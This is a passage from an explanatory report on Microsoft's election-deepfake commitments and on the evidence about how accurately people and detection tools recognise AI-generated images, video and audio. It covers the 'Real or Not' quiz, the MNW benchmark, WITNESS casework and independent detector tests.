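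The main independent review of the accord, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), had to rely on what the companies chose to report. It compared the eight commitments with the companies' replies to Warner, their progress updates and their answers to the center's own questions. Microsoft was among the six companies credited with responding all three times. In the detailed scorecard, the center rated Microsoft as having met six commitments. It gave the company partial credit for transparency, because Microsoft had mentioned no reports on removals, and no credit for assessing the election risks of its existing models.

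The center deliberately made these ratings generous. For each commitment, it kept a company's best rating from the three rounds, and it accepted every claim without checking it. Microsoft therefore received credit for detection because it described relevant tools, whether or not they worked. The center blames the accord, which set no common measures and gave outsiders no way to audit the signatories. It recommends that companies pay into a shared fund for independent audits.

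### Detection beside Microsoft's other measures

Microsoft also took measures that did not depend on recognizing a fake. It attached content credentials to images from its main consumer generators and from its Azure OpenAI service, although the accord excluded business products. It also let campaigns, election authorities and some newsrooms sign their own photographs and videos. Since anyone can strip these credentials, Microsoft proposed in *Meeting the moment* to add invisible watermarks, and fingerprints that could match a stripped image to a stored record. In February 2026, the company published a report on media integrity and authentication.

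Microsoft's voter campaign, "Check, Recheck, Vote", included the lab's "Real or Not" quiz. By September 2024 the company's campaigns had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States and drawn almost three million engagements, fewer than one for every hundred people reached. Neither number measures whether people became better at judging what they saw. The training figures are hard to reconcile. Smith counted more than 4,700 participants in over 150 sessions by September, but the March 2025 report gives just over 4,300 participants in nearly 200 sessions for all of 2024.

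Microsoft and OpenAI put $2 million into grants for AI education. One grant paid for WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, to train journalists before elections in Ghana, Georgia and Venezuela. Microsoft also helps lead the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force with WITNESS. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, banned projects that promote the use of synthetic media tools for disinformation.

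In its July 2024 white paper, *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Microsoft also asked the US Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute" and for rules requiring AI providers to label synthetic content. A fraud law could punish people who never signed an accord, though prosecutors would still need to prove that a recording was fake and find who made it. The labelling rule would favour companies that, like Microsoft, had already built labelling technology.

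### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024. Galligan, writing before Australia's election of 3 May, reported that several signatories had met in Munich in February 2025 to reconsider them. He said that candidates could still use the page for reporting deepfakes and that the lab was refining its image detection models. In January, Microsoft had met more than 150 people from Australian parties, newsrooms, universities and government to discuss the risks.

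Microsoft continued to report under the EU's code, and its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes how its search engine, Bing, handled the Dutch, Czech and Irish elections of late 2025. Bing took part in a rapid response system that lets fact-checkers and other groups alert companies to urgent problems, and it received no notifications. This is weak evidence that fakes were rare, because Bing does not host posts and a group that found a deepfake would more likely alert the social network where it was spreading.

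In the same report, Microsoft entered "N/A" in the EU form's field for the number of actions that followed from shared information. It explained that Bing draws on many sources, which makes it hard to trace an action to one tip. The report covers the period up to 31 December 2025, so it excludes the 2026 elections, such as the US midterms in November.

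## How well people and detectors spot AI-generated media

### The "Real or Not" quiz

The quiz in Microsoft's 2024 voter campaign was also an experiment. In each game, players see 15 images, one at a time, and decide whether each is real or AI-generated. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed completed games from 1 to 8 August 2024, in which about 12,500 people made roughly 287,000 judgments. The game drew images at random from 350 real photographs and around 700 AI images. Most of the AI images came from diffusion models such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, and some were faces made by GANs.

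Players were right 62% of the time. They recognized AI images in 121,735 of 193,779 viewings, or 63%. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for real photographs, but its totals imply that players identified about 59% of them correctly and called the other two in five or so fake.

Roca and colleagues describe the result as only slightly better than flipping a coin. But the overall score is a poor measure of ability, because about two thirds of the images were AI-generated and a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The average of players' success rates on real and AI-generated images, 61%, is a better measure because it estimates what they would score if half the images were real.

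The paper reports 17,340 completed games, which at 15 images each makes 260,100 judgments, about 27,000 fewer than its stated total. It does not explain the difference. Even if the extra judgments were all correct or all incorrect, accuracy on the other 260,100 would be between 58% and 68%.

With so many judgments, the choice of images affects the results more than chance differences among players. The researchers picked some easy and some hard images from each generator, but in unequal proportions, and they warn against using the results to rank generators.

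Players did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Roca and colleagues suggest that people read faces well enough to notice small faults in them. That can't be the whole explanation, because players were right less than half the time on the GAN faces, which were made with older technology. Those faces look like amateur snapshots, while Midjourney and similar tools tend to produce a polished studio look that the public may have learned to recognize.

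Players also scored below 50% on inpainting, in which AI replaces one part of a real photograph. To make these images, the researchers' software selected an object, a second model described it, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a replacement from the description. Most of the pixels are still real, so viewers have little to notice. A propagandist could use the same method to add a person to a meeting.

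The three images that players misjudged most often were real photographs from the US National Archives. Only 12.6% of players recognized the hardest one as real. It shows American troops in Afghanistan and a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of the camera's fast shutter.

The players had chosen to take a quiz about fake images, so unlike someone scrolling through a news feed, they knew to look for fakes. They may also have known more about the subject than most people. The image generators are more than two years old, and Roca and colleagues expect their figure to overstate how well people do now.

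### Why other studies get different answers

Other experiments do not show a simple decline. A team led by Matthew Groh at Northwestern University tested more than 50,000 people, who recognized 76% of AI images and 74% of real ones (Kellogg Insight, *When Put to the Test*, 2025). Results for portraits vary widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found an accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing, while *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found 85%.

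| Study | Participants | AI images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | About 12,500 | Mix of easy and hard, many subjects | 62% |
| Groh's team | Over 50,000 | The 450 most realistic of 3,000 | About 75% |
| Pavão | 165 | Most realistic of several Midjourney attempts | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | GPT-4o and Imagen 3 copies of real portraits | 85% |

Pavão and the Kims both used generators from 2025, yet their results differ by 31 percentage points, probably in large part because of how the images were selected. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, reasoning that people who share AI pictures do the same. The Kims asked each generator to describe a real portrait and then draw it from that description, and they do not mention discarding weak results. In a second experiment by Groh's team, participants did much better on images that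 had not been selected for realism. Someone trying to deceive will pick the best image available, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to deliberate fakes.

Viewing time and age also affect accuracy. Groh's participants recognized 72% of AI images when they had one second to look and 80% when they had ten. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, which implies a gap of roughly 24 points between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds. The decline was less than half as steep on computers. These participants also volunteered, many of them through social media, so the averages may not hold for the general public.

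### What 95% accuracy means

In the quiz paper, Roca and colleagues write that the lab's detector is right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images, far more often than the players. They do not describe the test images, say whether the detector had trained on the same generators, or give a separate figure for compressed or edited files.

Even if the figure holds everywhere, most alarms will be false when fakes are rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 images. How far an alarm should change someone's mind depends on how often the detector flags each kind of image:

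odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of AI images flagged ÷ share of real images flagged)

The ratio in brackets is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, for the detector and about 63 ÷ 41, or 1.5, for the quiz players. If 1 image in 100 is AI-generated, as in that example, about 16% of the images the detector flags are AI-generated, compared with under 2% of those the players flag.

The same detector would be much more useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious files. If half of those files are AI-generated, 95% of its alarms would be correct. But a social network that scans every upload needs far fewer false positives. If 1 image in 100 is AI-generated, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes must wrongly flag no more than about 1 real image in 940 for 90% of its alarms to be correct.

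Some detectors come closer to that, at least on clean images. The one in *SSAFE* (2026) correctly identified 98.3% of recent photographs from smartphones and photo-sharing sites as real, wrongly flagging about 1 in 59. It also caught 94% to 100% of the images from most of the generators tested. If 1 image in 100 were AI-generated, a little over a third of the detector's alarms would be correct.

### The MNW benchmark

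Developers usually test their detectors on different images, which makes their scores hard to compare. In July 2025 the lab released a shared test set, the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS (MNW) benchmark, with Northwestern's Security and AI Lab and the human rights group WITNESS. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) explains its design. A peer-reviewed version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in March 2026. The dataset was last updated in spring 2026, according to Microsoft's project page.

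MNW tests generalization better than older test sets because it has a few examples from each of many generators, while the older sets often had many examples from only a few. Suppose a detector catches 95% of images from eight familiar generators and 50% of those from 35 others. It would score 95% on a test of the eight alone, but 58% on a test with equal samples from all 43. Small samples also let the developers include services that people can only use by hand through a website.

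The benchmark's first version had 250 images from each of 43 generators, or 10,750 in total. Using 250 images is enough to judge a detector on one generator, because if it catches 225 of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The benchmark also includes some images that its developers altered to mislead detectors.

The 270 videos support much weaker conclusions because there are only ten from each generator. A detector that catches nine of ten could have a true detection rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. Roca and colleagues point out that ten videos contain about 1,200 frames, but frames from the same video look very similar, so they add little independent evidence.

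For audio, Northwestern generated 250 clips with each of 40 voice-generation methods, then made three altered copies of every clip, for instance with added background noise, for a total of 40,000 files. Their median length is 2.6 seconds, and their words come from a collection of English speech. The suspicious recordings that WITNESS receives are often leaked phone calls, and some are in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish or Libyan Arabic. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, report that detectors were less accurate in these languages because they had not been trained on them. A good score on MNW's clips is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on such recordings.

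### Real cases from WITNESS

WITNESS contributed files that journalists and fact-checkers had sent to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious media to forensic experts. Each file has one of three labels:

- likely manipulated: the experts found evidence of AI manipulation
- likely authentic: they found no such evidence
- inconsistent: they could not reach a conclusion, for example because of poor quality, heavy compression or unfamiliarity with the language

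These labels are expert opinions, since nobody can be sure how most of the files were made. The experts also use detectors, so a new detector that resembles theirs may agree with the labels even when the labels are wrong.

The group's published cases show how detection can go wrong outside the laboratory. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, anlen (2025) recounts that detectors failed on an alleged military order sent by walkie-talkie in Sudan because their training data had no such audio. In Georgia, according to Wojciak and anlen, a detector flagged a video that was evidence in a case against protesters. Someone had blurred parts of the video and drawn a red circle around a key area, and the experts concluded that these were ordinary edits. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The video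 showed a large crowd from several camera angles, and the experts judged it authentic.

WITNESS used more than 40 cases to develop TRIED, a checklist for judging detection tools. It covers performance in real conditions, clear explanations, access, fairness, durability and how well a tool fits into a fact-checker's other work. Unlike MNW, it is not a dataset and produces no accuracy score. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its experts analysed gave no reliable result. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak write that proving a file is authentic is harder than showing that someone manipulated it. A detector that finds no trace of AI may have missed one.

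### What MNW cannot measure

MNW has too little authentic media to measure false positives well. A detector that called everything AI-generated would get a perfect score on the images, videos and voice clips that MNW's developers generated, because all of them are fake. The only authentic files are those that WITNESS's experts judged likely authentic, and the 2025 paper does not give their number. A copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, *MNW Benchmark Dataset*, lists 15,250 images but no separate folder of authentic ones.

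Testers can add their own authentic files, but their results will then depend on which files they choose. They would also need about 3,000 authentic images, all classified correctly, to be 95% confident that a detector's false-positive rate was below 1 in 1,000. Other datasets already include authentic material. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) presents one with more than 50 hours each of authentic and deepfake video of people talking.

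The 2025 paper on MNW gives no scores for any detector, including the lab's own. If the lab published its detector's results for each generator, readers could at least see how many fakes from each one it misses.

The terms forbid using the MNW dataset to train detectors, because a detector trained on the test files can score well on them and still fail on new ones. Users must share contact information and accept the conditions to access the copy on Hugging Face, but Roca and colleagues admit that they cannot prevent users from training on the files. They advise buyers not to evaluate commercial detectors with MNW, although that would be one of the most valuable uses of a shared test.

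The developers kept the dataset small partly to discourage training. The small size may not be much of a deterrent, since the *SSAFE* detector performed well after training on only 10,000 images, fewer than MNW contains. The rule against training is also easy to overlook, as Kertai (2026) recommends the dataset as a way to "train detection tools" in *Detecting Deepfakes*, a post for the Center for Data Innovation. The partners could protect the test better by keeping some files private and running developers' detectors on them.

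### Tests on processed and real-world media

Independent tests from 2026 suggest that detectors often fail on the kinds of files people share. For *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) generated images from descriptions of real photographs, so that detectors could not rely on differences in subject matter. They then applied up to five changes, such as compression, blur and added noise, to both the real and the generated images.

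Without retraining, the best conventional detector reached an AUC of 0.55 on the hardest processed images, where guessing scores 0.5. One detector scored 0.97 on an older benchmark and 0.44 on these images. Training on the new dataset raised the best score to 0.75. Even mild processing greatly reduced performance, mainly because detectors began to misclassify real images as fake. The quiz players' yes-or-no answers correspond to an AUC of about 0.61, but the players saw different images, without this processing, so the figures do not show that people would beat the detectors here.

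Detectors have similar trouble with images from news events. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten detectors did worse on this set than their average across eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. Most detectors also missed small edits, even when they had correctly classified the original photograph as real, so inpainting fools detectors as well as quiz players. Wojciak and anlen give two real-world examples, a picture of Nigerian officials at a conference in Tokyo and one of Ukrainian children holding signs linked to the Azov military unit.

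These results agree with Chandra and colleagues, who found that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 45% to 50% on deepfakes from 2024. General-purpose AI models are not yet a reliable substitute. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six of them on AI-generated faces, and the best, GPT-5.2, was 78.8% accurate. The six averaged 50.4% on faces from Google's Gemini 3.

Human review does not solve the problem for video either. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged 16,038 AI-generated videos of crises, and 633 of them, about 4%, convinced all five people who saw them that they were real. When the researchers set detectors to wrongly flag 5% of authentic videos, the detectors caught few of the 633 and did about as badly on a broader sample from the same generators.
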